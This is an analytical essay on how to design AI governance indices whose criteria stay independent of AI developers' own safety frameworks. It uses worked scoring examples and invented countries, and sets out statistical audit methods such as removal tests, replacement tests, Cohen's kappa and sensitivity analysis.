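The procedure has four steps:

1. State the public purpose of the index.
2. List the harms that would defeat that purpose, and what a government has a duty to do about each.
3. Turn each duty into a criterion that a researcher can check, with a pass mark.
4. Only then compare the list with developers' frameworks.

"Good AI governance" is too vague to be an index's purpose. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank on regulation, found that the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers" pursue broadly the same objectives: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, pursuing industrial policy, managing social and economic effects, and protecting national security and digital sovereignty. They prioritize these objectives differently, and an index maker also has to choose among them. One workable purpose is to measure how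 well a government protects people in its territory from serious harm by AI systems, wherever companies built those systems. This purpose deliberately leaves out industrial policy.

Suppose one harm on the list is the use of an AI model to help make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliges member states to prevent the development of such weapons on their territory. A criterion that follows from this duty is whether a public body can require tests for this danger and block the release of a model that fails them.

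The criterion on biological weapons can stay, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both cover them. The treaty banning these weapons is half a century older than the frameworks, and the argument for the criterion would be the same if no company had written a framework.

The panel should check the pass mark separately. If the draft calls a model too dangerous once it can help a "novice" with a basic technical background, the panel has copied OpenAI's definition of its High level. The panel should drop that wording unless it can justify the wording on other grounds, such as a public health agency's estimate of how many people have that much training.

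The comparison can also reveal a risk the panel missed. Developers worry about the theft of model weights, which a panel thinking mainly about harm to the public might overlook. The panel has its own reason to add theft to its list, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, which could lead to harms already on the list. But the panel should not use the comparison to remove anything. Manipulation of voters belongs on a list that starts from free elections, even though OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025.

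### Recording where a criterion came from

Criterion provenance is the record of where a criterion came from and who first set it as a standard. The record has to go back further than the immediate source. For example, "Developers must publish a safety framework" can be traced through California's SB 53 to the Seoul commitments of 2024 and Anthropic's policy of 2023. It is therefore a vendor-derived criterion, meaning that AI developers first set its content or pass mark, but it would look like a public standard if the record stopped at SB 53.

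Adams and colleagues keep part of such a record. They match the indicators in the Global Index on Responsible AI to the principles and policy areas in UNESCO's Recommendation, so readers can see that two of UNESCO's 11 policy areas, health and international co-operation, have no indicator. But the matching covers only the subjects of the indicators, not how countries are scored on them. Readers can't learn from it, for instance, why a law should earn more points than a guideline.

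A fuller entry might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A public body can stop the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Public purpose | Protect people from serious harm by AI systems |
| Source of the subject | Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV |
| Source of the pass mark | Criteria panel: the power must be in law and apply before release |
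| Overlap with company documents | Anthropic and OpenAI test for the same danger, but decide on release themselves |
| Developers' comments | One company asked for an exemption for models it uses only internally; the panel refused because staff could misuse those too |
| Evidence accepted | Laws and official decisions; no company documents |
| Classification | Shared subject, independent pass mark |
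| Approval | Names of panel members, date, date of next review |

The classification is a judgment, and people will sometimes disagree. Red teaming, for example, is much older than today's AI companies, but they have given it their own meaning. Publishing the whole entry lets a reader who disagrees reclassify the criterion.

### Four starting points

Index makers rarely derive duties from nothing. They usually start from one of four bodies of material, and each has gaps.

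| Starting point | Example | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental principles | OECD.AI Index; UNESCO's readiness method | Aims that many governments have accepted | Pass marks, and anything governments couldn't agree on |
| Human rights | Global Index on Responsible AI | Duties older than the AI industry | A way to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable |
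| Risk management in other dangerous industries | SaferAI's criteria for companies | Numerical limits on risk, and experience with licensing | Most harms to rights and work |
| Enacted law | Digital Policy Alert's database | Specific wording that anyone can check | Risks that no legislature has acted on |

Principles leave open how governments should carry them out. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, compared eleven sets of AI rules and found that governments drew on ten policy areas and imposed different requirements to carry out the same principle. An index's builders therefore still have to decide which requirements are good enough, and a developer's framework is a convenient source for that decision. The OECD builds its index partly from indicators its policy observatory already had, so the available data also influence how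 the index interprets a principle.

UNESCO's readiness method largely avoids the problem because it has no fixed pass marks. As Prabhakar and colleagues describe it, people from across a country review its laws, economy, education and technical capacity, and then recommend reforms. The process is useful to the country, but it doesn't produce scores that others can compare.

In September 2026, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. An index could take criteria for the most capable models from an official text like this. The index maker should find out who drafted the text before using it, since AI firms probably helped negotiate the Seoul commitments.

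Criteria can be based on human rights treaties, which bind governments and which no AI company can revise. The Global Index on Responsible AI starts from these treaties, but only one of its 17 policy indicators covers AI safety and security. Its makers could have used the right to life to support many more criteria on dangerous models. But rights law offers little help in deciding whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

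Other industries have answered that kind of question. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has the data to set a comparable figure for AI. Regulation in these industries is also not always independent. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, investigators criticised the American regulator for delegating too much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Index makers who draw on aviation should adopt its practice of setting limits on risk, but be wary of letting companies assess their own products.

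Enacted law is the easiest material to check. Digital Policy Alert, an independent record of changes in digital policy, links each finding to an official source and lets anyone download the data. But law covers only what legislators have already addressed. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 950 governance documents by the risks and sectors they cover. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that took part, lists the least covered risks as AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort. Real estate was among the least covered sectors, so criteria taken from existing AI rules might miss software that screens tenants. Enacted law can also reintroduce developers' own standards, as SB 53 does.

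A combination of sources would probably work best. Human rights and other existing public duties are the strongest basis for the list of harms. Other industries are a good source of questions about who checks and who can refuse approval. Enacted law shows how to word a criterion so that two researchers read it the same way. Intergovernmental principles are most useful at the end, as a check for missing subjects.

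### How the Global Index on Responsible AI scores an indicator

A criterion whose subject comes from a good source can still have a poor scoring rule. Adams and colleagues give each of their 17 policy indicators up to 22 points: 16 for what they call frameworks (national laws, policies, strategies and guidelines) and six for government initiatives.

| Component | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Type of document (for example, 12 for a binding law, 7 for a guideline, 1 for a draft) | 12 |
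| Applies across sectors | 1 |
| The government consulted stakeholders | 1 |
| Provisions for carrying it out, such as a responsible body and monitoring | 1 |
| Coverage of the indicator's subject | 1 |
| Government initiatives, at 2 points each | 6 |

For example, a binding law might apply across sectors, follow a consultation, name a responsible body without providing for monitoring, and cover half of the listed elements of the subject. It would earn 12 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 15. If it exempts defence and security, Adams and colleagues multiply this by 0.9, leaving 13.5. Two initiatives add 4 points, for a total of 17.5 out of 22, or about 80 on the index's 100-point scale. A law that covers only the government or only private actors would get half marks for the framework, unless the researchers had recorded a second one.

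When researchers record two frameworks for an indicator, the index averages their scores, on the assumption that the frameworks complement each other. A country can therefore lose points by publishing guidance on its own law. Suppose a law with no defence exemption earns 15 points, and the government then publishes a guideline on how to apply it, which earns 8.5. The average would be 11.75, and the country's score on the indicator would fall by about 15 points out of 100.

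A larger problem for independence is that coverage of the subject is worth only one point in 22. A national law that set a safety standard and one that told developers to write their own would both get 12 points for being binding, and might differ by a point or less on coverage. Starting from human rights therefore keeps developers from choosing the index's subjects, but they can still set the standard inside a law that it credits. The effect is limited for now because the index counts only national and some international rules. SB 53, a state law, earns the United States no points, but a federal version would count.

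The 2026 edition removed one way for companies to affect the score. In the first edition, non-state actors, including the private sector, universities and civil society, accounted for 20% of the score. The new edition counts only civil society organisations and gives them 10%. Adams and colleagues wanted to emphasise civil society's role in accountability and reduce researchers' work, so independence from companies seems to have been a side benefit.

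Each country's answers are checked at three levels. A researcher in the country first finds the evidence in its original language, archives it and justifies each answer. A coordinator or regional supervisor then looks for gaps. A global reviewer assesses both the answers and the evidence, and can send a questionnaire back several times. A central team then looks for inconsistencies between countries. Questions of method are settled for everyone in a shared forum. An audit trail records comments, revisions and approvals, which would make quiet changes like those at the World Bank much harder. The team also publishes its researchers' handbook, dataset and scoring script, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

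### Tying each score to a provision

In their August 2026 framework, Prabhakar and colleagues use only official documents and give much more weight to the content of a policy. Their 25 criteria fall into five equally weighted categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic impact. Each criterion has several sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 to 5.

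The evaluator first freezes the portfolio by listing every law, strategy, budget and official guideline that the assessment covers and setting a cut-off date, so that nobody can add a favourable document after seeing a weak result. For each sub-criterion, the evaluator reads the relevant text, picks the highest description that the evidence fully supports, cites the provision and explains the choice.

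One sub-criterion is whether safety standards cover the risks of advanced AI. In short, its five descriptions (the "anchors") are:

1. No standard covers these risks.
2. The policy recognises the risks but sets no concrete standard.
3. At least one concrete standard exists, but it leaves out some of the risks or systems.
4. The standards are clear, deal with the most important risks and specify the situations they apply to.
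5. The standards are also detailed, can adapt as models become more capable, and provide for monitoring and review.

A policy can score well without using the word "frontier" if its rules cover the relevant systems, so policies don't earn points just for using developers' vocabulary. A separate sub-criterion measures legal force. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 on it, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get 2. Singapore can still score highly elsewhere for the quality of its guidance.

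Prabhakar and colleagues also distinguish a missing rule from missing evidence. A score of 1 means that a proper search found no provision. If the evaluator can't tell, perhaps because a key document has no reliable translation, the item is "not scorable" and is left out of the average. A country with scores of 4 and 2 and one unscorable item therefore averages 3. Scoring the unknown item as 1 would lower the average to about 2.3.

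The anchors don't make clear how to score a national law that requires each developer to write its own safety standard. The standard would be in a company document, outside the portfolio, so one evaluator might find no concrete standard and give a 2, while another might count the duty to write one and give a 3. The 25 criteria include independent auditing and enforceability, but none specifically covers who sets the standard that auditors check and regulators enforce.

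Prabhakar and colleagues propose that several people score each portfolio separately and measure their agreement before any discussion. Nobody has yet applied the framework to a complete portfolio, so we don't know whether evaluators would disagree. Prabhakar and colleagues also acknowledge that their criteria contain value judgments, such as giving weight to enforceable rights. Their review of earlier work includes SaferAI's criteria, but it describes each source's contribution in general terms, so a reader can't trace an individual criterion to its source.

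### One criterion, rewritten

An index can deal with the unclear case by asking directly who holds each power. Take the criterion "Developers must publish a safety framework", which gives a country 100 for yes and 0 for no. Four questions can replace it, each worth up to two points:

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold for a dangerous model? | The developer | The developer, with a public body's approval | A public body, with published reasons |
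| Who checks the tests? | The developer | Outside evaluators whom the developer chooses | A public body, or evaluators it appoints |
| Who can stop a release? | Only the developer | A public body, after release | A public body, before release |
| What happens on breach? | Nothing | A fine | A fine and an order to fix or withdraw the model |

Varnia and Ostrey are two invented countries. Varnia is home to several frontier developers. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and fines them for breaking their own rules. Ostrey has no frontier developer and doesn't require anyone to publish a framework. Its product-safety regulator sets limits for AI models sold there and accepts reports from evaluators hired by developers. The regulator can block a model before release and fine companies that break the rules.

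| | Varnia | Ostrey |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0 | 2 |
| Checking | 0 | 1 |
| Stopping a release | 0 | 2 |
| Breach | 1 | 1 |
| Rewritten criterion | 1 of 8 (12.5) | 6 of 8 (75) |

The two countries swap ranks even though neither has changed its law. The rewritten version also separates real laws that get the same score under the original. California's SB 53 would get one point, for its fines. Illinois's mandatory outside evaluation would earn at least one point on checking, where California would get none.

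Publishing a framework still has some value, so the index could keep it as a separate criterion under transparency, justified by the public's interest in information about dangerous products. Varnia would then get credit for openness, but not for a safety standard that its government never set.

The new questions measure who decides but don't assess the quality of the decision. If Ostrey's regulator copied its threshold from a company without giving reasons, the country would meet only part of the top description on thresholds. The panel might reasonably give it one point, which would lower the total to 62.5. But a regulator could publish reasons for a threshold that is much too weak. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing thresholds across countries, though they would need technical experts to interpret the differences.

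A government could also abuse the power to stop a release, for example by blocking models that generate criticism of it. The index should therefore include a criterion for whether a court can review the regulator's decisions. Otherwise, an authoritarian government with strict control over AI companies could get full marks.

### Who decides and who advises

A panel should approve the purpose, the list of harms and the pass marks. Its members should include people who understand the harms, such as human rights lawyers, public health officials, trade unionists and consumer advocates, along with safety engineers from other industries and AI researchers from universities or public institutes. Some members should come from countries that mostly import AI, since people from the Global South were largely absent when governments and companies wrote the first rules for frontier AI.

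People who work for an AI developer or have a financial interest in one should not vote on criteria, and neither should officials of the governments that the index ranks. A complete ban on past ties would be harder to maintain, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or taken money from one. It is probably enough to publish past ties and have members sit out decisions that concern the companies they had ties to.

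The EU's arrangements for the AI Act show one way to keep these roles apart. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The Act also has a separate Scientific Panel. An index could use a similar separation, with a forum of companies and civil society groups that comments and an independent panel that decides. Giving commercial interests a co-chair makes sense in the forum because it only advises, but it would be a mistake on the panel that sets pass marks.

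Developers are most useful once the panel has a draft. The panel can ask them technical questions, such as how long a test for biological risks takes or how much access an outside evaluator needs. It can also invite them to point out factual mistakes and requirements that no company could meet. Developers should comment in writing, and the panel should publish each comment with its reply.

Suppose a draft criterion requires evaluators to have access to a model for 30 days before release, and a company objects that the tests take only five. If independent evaluators confirm this, the panel can shorten the period. If the company instead argues that a failed test shouldn't delay a release, it is asking the panel to accept more risk on the public's behalf, and the panel should decide that on its own.

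### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer, so questions about how a government controls its own developers don't apply to them. An index maker could score these countries zero on such questions or leave the questions out. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted indicators, two of them about domestic developers, and a country with no developers averages 60 on the other eight. With zeros on those two, it scores 48, which penalises it for not having an AI industry. Without the two indicators, it scores 60. A country with the same eight results and weak control of one developer, scoring 30 on both indicators, would get 54. It might deserve to score below the first country, but the 54 and the 60 aren't directly comparable because only the 54 includes control of developers.

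Better criteria would cover what a government can do about any model that people in the country use, as Ostrey's law does. South Korea's AI Basic Act already requires certain foreign providers to have a representative in the country, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. An index could also score countries on whether the government can obtain a foreign developer's test results, whether companies must report incidents that affect residents, and whether people who are harmed can claim compensation.

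Small countries may have such powers on paper but little leverage, because a developer could leave the market. Regional rules can help, and an index should give credit for them, as the Global Index on Responsible AI does for EU law. Questions that only a host country can answer, such as whether inspectors can enter a developer's offices, could go in a separate module outside the main score.

The score should also exclude a country's wealth and computing power. Prabhakar and colleagues report both as background, so that readers can see how hard a policy would be to carry out and don't mistake a large AI industry for a good law.

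### What independence costs

Criteria written this way contain less technical detail than a developer's framework. For example, asking who sets the threshold for a dangerous model doesn't help a government decide what the threshold should be. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest adding specialised modules for subjects such as foundation models and AI agents alongside a fixed core. Developers could contribute heavily to the technical parts of such a module without affecting the main score.

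Updating takes longer too. A panel that drafts criteria, invites comments and replies to them may need most of a year, and a developer can revise its framework several times in that time. But questions about who holds a power go out of date more slowly than a definition of dangerous capability. Of the criteria in the worked examples above, only the "novice" threshold would need regular revision. The delay matters more when a new kind of system appears, as AI agents did. General wording helps. Under Prabhakar and colleagues' approach, a country can get credit for broad rules that already cover agents, even if no law mentions them.

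The most serious drawback is probably that results become harder to compare. The index would no longer match what companies report about themselves, and changing the criteria would also make it harder to compare with its own earlier editions. Adams and colleagues faced this in 2026, when their revisions made overall scores unsuitable for comparison with 2024. They matched 14 indicators across the two editions and compared only equivalent evidence, such as whether a binding framework existed. An index maker who rewrites a criterion could score countries on both the old and new wording for one edition, so that readers can see how much of a country's change comes from the new wording.

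Replacing one yes-or-no question with four also adds work. An index of 135 countries would need 540 answers instead of 135, and each new answer takes more legal judgment. Scorers will disagree more often about who can really stop a release than about whether a law requires a published document. An index with a small budget could therefore rewrite only its criteria on AI safety, where developers' influence is greatest, and leave subjects such as children's rights or public procurement as they are.

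## How can a finished index be tested for dependence on vendors' standards?

Outsiders can test whether an index depends on developers' standards if its publisher releases the criteria, the weights and each country's scores. The audit has five steps:

1. Two people separately trace each criterion to whoever first set it as a standard.
2. The auditor adds up the weight of the vendor-derived criteria.
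3. The auditor removes those criteria and recalculates the ranking.
4. The auditor replaces them with independent criteria on the same subjects and recalculates again.
5. The auditor varies the weights at random and reports a range of ranks for each country.

Statisticians who audit indices already do the last step and often remove single indicators. Nobody appears to have run all five steps on an AI index.

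### Tracing the criteria

Both coders need to work from the same written definition of a vendor-derived criterion. They should finish classifying the criteria before they see any country's scores, so that neither can reclassify a criterion to help or hurt a particular country.

They should also report how often they agreed. A simple percentage is too flattering, because two people who assigned labels at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

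$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of criteria on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose an index has 40 equally weighted criteria. Both coders call eight of them vendor-derived and 26 independent. Only the first coder calls another four vendor-derived, and only the second calls the remaining two vendor-derived. They therefore agree on 34 of 40, or 85%. The first coder called 30% of the criteria vendor-derived and the second called 25%, so they would be expected to agree on 60% by chance (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75). Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

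The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements. The auditor can run every later test twice, counting the disputed criteria first as vendor-derived and then as independent. In this example, the vendor-derived share of the index is between 20% and 35%.

### Removing the vendor-derived criteria

If $D$ is the set of vendor-derived criteria and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, their share of the total weight is

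$$v = \sum_{i \in D} w_i$$

A country's score then splits into two parts:

$$S_c = v\,A_c + (1 - v)\,B_c$$

$A_c$ is the country's average on the vendor-derived criteria, and $B_c$ is its average on the rest. If the auditor removes the vendor-derived criteria and scales up the other weights to total 100%, the country's score becomes $B_c$, a change of $v(B_c - A_c)$.

"Safety and Security" carries 3% of the weight in the Global Index on Responsible AI, so removing it could change a country's score before penalties by at most 3 points out of 100. Even a small change can alter a country's rank in the middle of the ranking, where many countries have similar scores.

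The weight alone doesn't show whether the criteria affect the result. Suppose an index has four equally weighted criteria, two of them vendor-derived:

| | Vendor-derived 1 | Vendor-derived 2 | Independent 1 | Independent 2 | All four | Without the vendor-derived pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Country Y | 30 | 30 | 75 | 75 | 52.5 | 75 |

X leads Y by 60 to 52.5 when all four criteria are counted, but Y leads by 75 to 40 without the two vendor-derived criteria, so X's first place depends on those two.

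X's first place may still be correct, because a criterion can be sound even if a company thought of it first. The vendor-derived criteria might cover the testing of dangerous models, while the other two cover compensation and the government's own use of AI. Y could be weak in testing, and removing those criteria would hide that weakness.

Removing any large part of an index can change its ranking, so the auditor also needs to compare the effect of removing the vendor-derived criteria with the effect of removing others. In the example, there are six ways to remove two criteria, and X loses its lead only when the auditor removes the vendor-derived pair. In a larger index, the auditor could remove a thousand random groups of criteria, one at a time, each with about the same total weight as the vendor-derived group. If few of these removals change the ranking as much as removing the vendor-derived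 group does, the index depends unusually heavily on that group.

The auditor must remove all the vendor-derived criteria at once. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted criteria, four of them vendor-derived. Country X scores 80 on each of those four and 50 on each of the other six, while country Y scores 50 on each of the four and 60 on each of the six. X leads 62 to 56 on the full index and still leads if any one vendor-derived criterion is removed, but Y leads 60 to 50 when all four are removed.

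| Criteria removed | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 56 |
| One vendor-derived | 60 | 56.7 |
| One independent | 63.3 | 55.6 |
| All four vendor-derived | 50 | 60 |

X stays ahead whichever single criterion the auditor removes, but falls 10 points behind when all four go.

For a full ranking, the auditor can summarise the effect with a formula from the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the manual it wrote with the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The formula gives the average number of places by which $M$ countries move:

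$$R_S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\left|\text{Rank}_{\text{original}}(c) - \text{Rank}_{\text{new}}(c)\right|$$

The average can hide large changes, so the auditor should also list the biggest moves. If ten of 135 countries move 27 places each and the rest stay where they are, $R_S$ is only 2. The auditor should also compare the scores themselves, because developers' standards could raise every country's score without changing the order. If the index calls countries above 60 "adequate", for example, the auditor should report how many pass that mark before and after.

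A similar test can remove company documents as evidence while keeping the criteria, as in the recalculation of the World Internet Conference's tiers.

### Replacing them with independent criteria

The replacement test keeps the subject but changes who set the standard. Suppose the vendor-derived pair in the four-criterion example asks whether developers must publish a safety framework and whether they publish the results of their own tests. The auditor could ask instead whether a public body can stop the release of a dangerous model, and whether evaluators appointed by a public body test models. Researchers then score X and Y on the new questions. Two possible outcomes are:

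| Version of the index | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 52.5 | X by 7.5 |
| Pair removed | 40 | 75 | Y by 35 |
| Pair replaced: X scores 75 and 70, Y scores 35 and 30 | 56.3 | 53.8 | X by 2.5 |
| Pair replaced: X scores 50 and 40, Y scores 60 and 60 | 42.5 | 67.5 | Y by 25 |

In the first outcome, X controls dangerous models well by either standard, so its lead depends on the index covering that subject but not on using developers' standards to score it. In the second, X leads only if developers' own standards count as good control. The removal test gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether X's lead depends on those standards.

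A replacement can also change the ranking just by being harder. Suppose X scores 16 on each of the new criteria and Y scores 6. The ratio between their scores is the same as with 80 and 30, but X's total falls to 28 and Y's to 40.5, so Y takes the lead. The stricter criteria have the same official weight as before but much less influence, because the countries' scores on them are closer together. The auditor can correct for this by rescaling the new scores to have the same average and spread across countries as the old ones.

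The auditor can influence the outcome by choosing the replacement criteria. An auditor who dislikes X could pick criteria on which it does badly. To prevent this, the auditor should publish the new criteria before scoring begins, and preferably try two versions of each. If X leads under one version and trails under the other, its rank depends on what people mean by control.

Replacing criteria is the most expensive step. Replacing two in an index of 135 countries takes 270 new answers, or 540 if two people score each country. An auditor with little money could start with a random sample of 20 countries. The other steps need only the published data and the coders' time.

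### Varying the weights

In the last step, the auditor draws thousands of random sets of weights, recalculates the ranking each time, and reports the range that contains, say, 90% of each country's ranks. The auditor should do this for the original index and again after removal and replacement. If a country ranks between 10th and 14th in the original but between 30th and 36th after replacement, the source of the criteria affects its rank much more than their exact weights do.

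Random weights can't replace the other tests. In the four-criterion example, X leads whenever the vendor-derived pair carries more than about 41% of the weight:

$$50v = 35(1-v) \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{35}{85} \approx 0.41$$

The 50 is X's lead on the vendor-derived pair, and the 35 is Y's lead on the other pair. If the auditor lets each weight vary by up to 15% in either direction and rescales the total to 100%, the vendor-derived pair's share of the weight never falls below 42.5%. X comes first in every draw, so its lead looks robust. But if every possible set of weights is equally likely, X leads in about 63% of draws.

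### What a statistical audit checks

The OECD handbook separates two kinds of analysis. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much scores and ranks could change under other reasonable choices. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much each choice contributes to that change. The handbook lists seven things to vary:

- which indicators the index includes;
- errors in the data;
- how the index fills gaps;
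- how it scales the indicators;
- the method for setting weights;
- the rule for combining indicators;
- the values of the weights.

The handbook demonstrates the method on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking from 2001. A computer repeatedly picked a scaling method, a combining rule, a weighting method and one of 20 experts to supply weights, and sometimes dropped one of the eight indicators. Across 23 countries, ranks moved an average of almost three places from the original. The Netherlands ranked about sixth under one combination of rules and about 16th under another. The handbook concludes that if these choices reflected real disagreement among experts, the index was not a robust measure of technological achievement.

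The result was much more stable in a second analysis, which assumed that everybody had agreed to use a weighted average. The added stability came from treating that choice as settled, not from better data. An index's apparent robustness therefore depends partly on which choices the auditor questions, and the handbook's list of those choices doesn't include who set the criteria.

An auditor could add that to the list as a switch with three settings: keep the vendor-derived criteria, remove them or replace them. The handbook's measure of sensitivity would then show how much the switch matters for a country:

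$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(E(\text{Rank} \mid X_i)\big)}{\text{Var}(\text{Rank})}$$

$X_i$ is the setting of the switch. The numerator is the variance of the country's average rank across the three settings, and the denominator is the variance of its rank across all the recalculations. Suppose a country's average rank is 20 if the auditor keeps the criteria, 30 if the auditor removes them and 28 if the auditor replaces them. If the settings are equally likely, the variance of these averages is about 18.7. If the total variance is 50, the switch by itself accounts for about 37% of the variance in the country's rank.

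The JRC also audits indices for other organisations. In its audit of the Commitment to Reducing Inequality Index, an Oxfam ranking, the JRC (2017) tested the weights, the formula for combining scores and the estimates for missing data. It found ranks robust for only one-third of countries, but still judged the index reliable and its framework statistically coherent. Index makers request these audits themselves, so a publisher who expects a bad result can avoid being audited.

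An index could pass such an audit even if every criterion came from one interested party. Suppose an association of AI developers writes 20 criteria based on its members' frameworks. The data are complete, the criteria correlate well and the ranking barely changes under other weights. The index could be statistically excellent and still measure how closely each country follows the association's view of good governance. The removal test wouldn't help, because it would leave no criteria for ranking countries. Only replacing the criteria with outside ones could reveal the problem.

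Checks for coherence might even discourage an index maker from adding independent criteria. Auditors generally prefer indicators that correlate positively, because such indicators seem to measure a single concept. If 19 criteria come from developers and one comes from human rights law, the human rights criterion may correlate weakly with the others and look faulty.

The handbook says that robustness can't guarantee a sensible index, and that the main challenge is getting the underlying concept right. But a reader who sees "audited by the Joint Research Centre" on an index could easily assume that the auditors had approved its idea of good governance.

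### How stable is the Global Index on Responsible AI?

Adams and colleagues publish unusually detailed robustness results for the 2026 edition of their index. A statistical pre-audit used an adapted JRC tool to compare 47 rankings. Forty-two covered every combination of seven scaling methods, three sets of weights and two ways of aggregating the pillars. The other five used only the order of countries, not the size of the gaps between them.

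In the 15 versions closest to the published method, about a third of countries moved five places or fewer and about two-thirds moved ten or fewer. The remaining third, 47 countries, moved more than ten. The published ranges leave out the highest and lowest result for each country:

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
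| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

The United States stays ahead of China throughout these ranges, but China's published rank is close to the best in its range and South Africa's is close to the worst in its own. This may be partly because some versions gave the three pillars equal weight, which raises the share for civil society engagement from 10% to 33%. That would hurt a country where independent groups have little influence and help one where they are active.

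The ranges would be wider if they included geometric means, which changed the ranking most. Adams and colleagues exclude these from the published ranges because many countries have zeros on some indicators, and zeros lower a geometric mean severely. The pre-audit had already reduced this effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before combining them and subtracting 50 afterwards. With equal weights, scores of 90 and 10 combine to about 42 with this adjustment and 30 without it. Excluding geometric means is defensible, but a reader who thinks strong laws shouldn't make up for missing ones would want to see those results.

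A few countries' ranks depend on how missing data are filled in. Palestine lacked data for eight of the 15 indicators that come from other organisations, and its rank changed by at least ten places when the pre-audit stopped using estimates from similar countries. Antigua and Barbuda's rank also changed by at least ten places.

The pre-audit also removed indicators one at a time. Removing low-carbon energy had the largest effect, moving countries by 34 places in total, or an average of a quarter of a place across 135 countries. No single indicator dominates the ranking, but this test doesn't show what would happen if a whole group of related indicators were removed. Outsiders could check this with the published data and scoring script.

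There is less evidence on whether two researchers would score the same country alike. The methodology doesn't report how often independent researchers agreed. The team could use the index's audit trail to calculate how often reviewers changed an answer, but that rate isn't the same as kappa, because a reviewer who sees the first answer may be inclined to accept it. To estimate kappa properly, the team could have a second researcher score 10 or 15 countries without seeing the first researcher's answers.

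Adams and colleagues call the pre-audit independent but don't name the auditor. One member of the index team also appears to have co-written the guide to the JRC's tool. That may only mean the team knew the method well, but naming the auditor would show whether the pre-audit was independent.

### What a publisher should make public

An auditor needs each country's score on every indicator, the evidence for it and a note explaining the judgment. In a 2024 comparison of five AI indices and tools, Fattorini and colleagues listed only their own vibrancy tool at Stanford and the OECD's policy observatory as having publicly available data. A user of Stanford's tool can run a simple removal test by setting an indicator's weight to zero. To run a replacement test, the user would have to download the data and add the new criterion.

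For its newer OECD.AI Index, the OECD describes how it harmonises data, fills gaps, and scales, weights and combines the indicators. An auditor would need all of this information to decide which choices to vary.

Publishers should also disclose the interests of everybody who helps choose criteria or assign scores. The OECD's *AI Index* page names the organisations in the expert group behind the index, including the JRC and Stanford HAI, which publishes a rival index. One of the group's two co-chairs is chief executive of Axitrack.AI. This is a good start, but a list of employers doesn't show who owns shares in an AI developer or has done paid work for one. The JRC would be an awkward choice to audit this index, since its experts helped to develop it.

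Governments and companies should see the factual findings about them at the same time and have the same deadline to reply, perhaps four weeks. The publisher should require them to support any correction with evidence it can release. Neither should see the draft ranking, because a government that knows it is about to fall seven places has a stronger reason to apply pressure, as China did with *Doing Business*. The publisher should then post all correction requests and its response to each. But a large developer may have more policy staff than a small country's digital ministry, so extra time for small governments would be reasonable if the publisher announced it in advance.

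Each edition also needs a date, a version number and a permanent copy. Oxford Insights replaced its December 2025 ranking in January, so an auditor who downloaded the scores in one month and the method in the other could mistake a correction for a calculation error. The publisher should also release its log of score changes, which should include changes to the recorded source of each criterion. If a government replaces a threshold it had copied from a developer with one of its own, the criterion may no longer be vendor-derived.

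### A precedent from university rankings

University rankings already have an outside audit. The IREG Observatory, an association based in Brussels, began the initiative in 2009. *The IREG Ranking Audit*, which Federkeil wrote while he was the association's vice-president, describes the procedure. A ranking organisation applies and writes a report on itself. A team of auditors, none of whom may be rankers, asks further questions and drafts its findings. The organisation can comment on the draft and appeal against the result.

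The auditors score 20 criteria from 1 ("not sufficient") to 6 ("distinguished"). Ten core criteria count double, so the maximum is 180 points. To pass, a ranking needs at least 108 points and a score of at least 3 ("adequate") on every core criterion. A ranking that scored 3 on all 20 criteria would get 90 points and fail.

Several core criteria would suit AI indices well. They require a ranking to state its purpose, choose relevant and valid indicators, publish its weights, use data that others can verify, and publish each institution's score on every indicator so that readers can check the total. None of the 20 criteria covers who first set the standards behind the indicators. None specifically covers who pays for the ranking either, though a general criterion on measures that make a ranking more credible might.

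The procedure is less independent than the ban on rankers suggests. IREG's Executive Committee makes the final decision, and the association's members are rankers, university rectors and people who analyse rankings, according to IREG Observatory's *IREG Guidelines 2023 for Stakeholders of Academic Rankings* (2023). Federkeil worked for CHE, a German organisation that publishes a university ranking. In November 2024, the IREG Observatory admitted seven universities as full members, so institutions that appear in rankings also belong to the body that audits those rankings. An AI equivalent would be an audit association whose members included Oxford Insights, OpenAI and several ministries.

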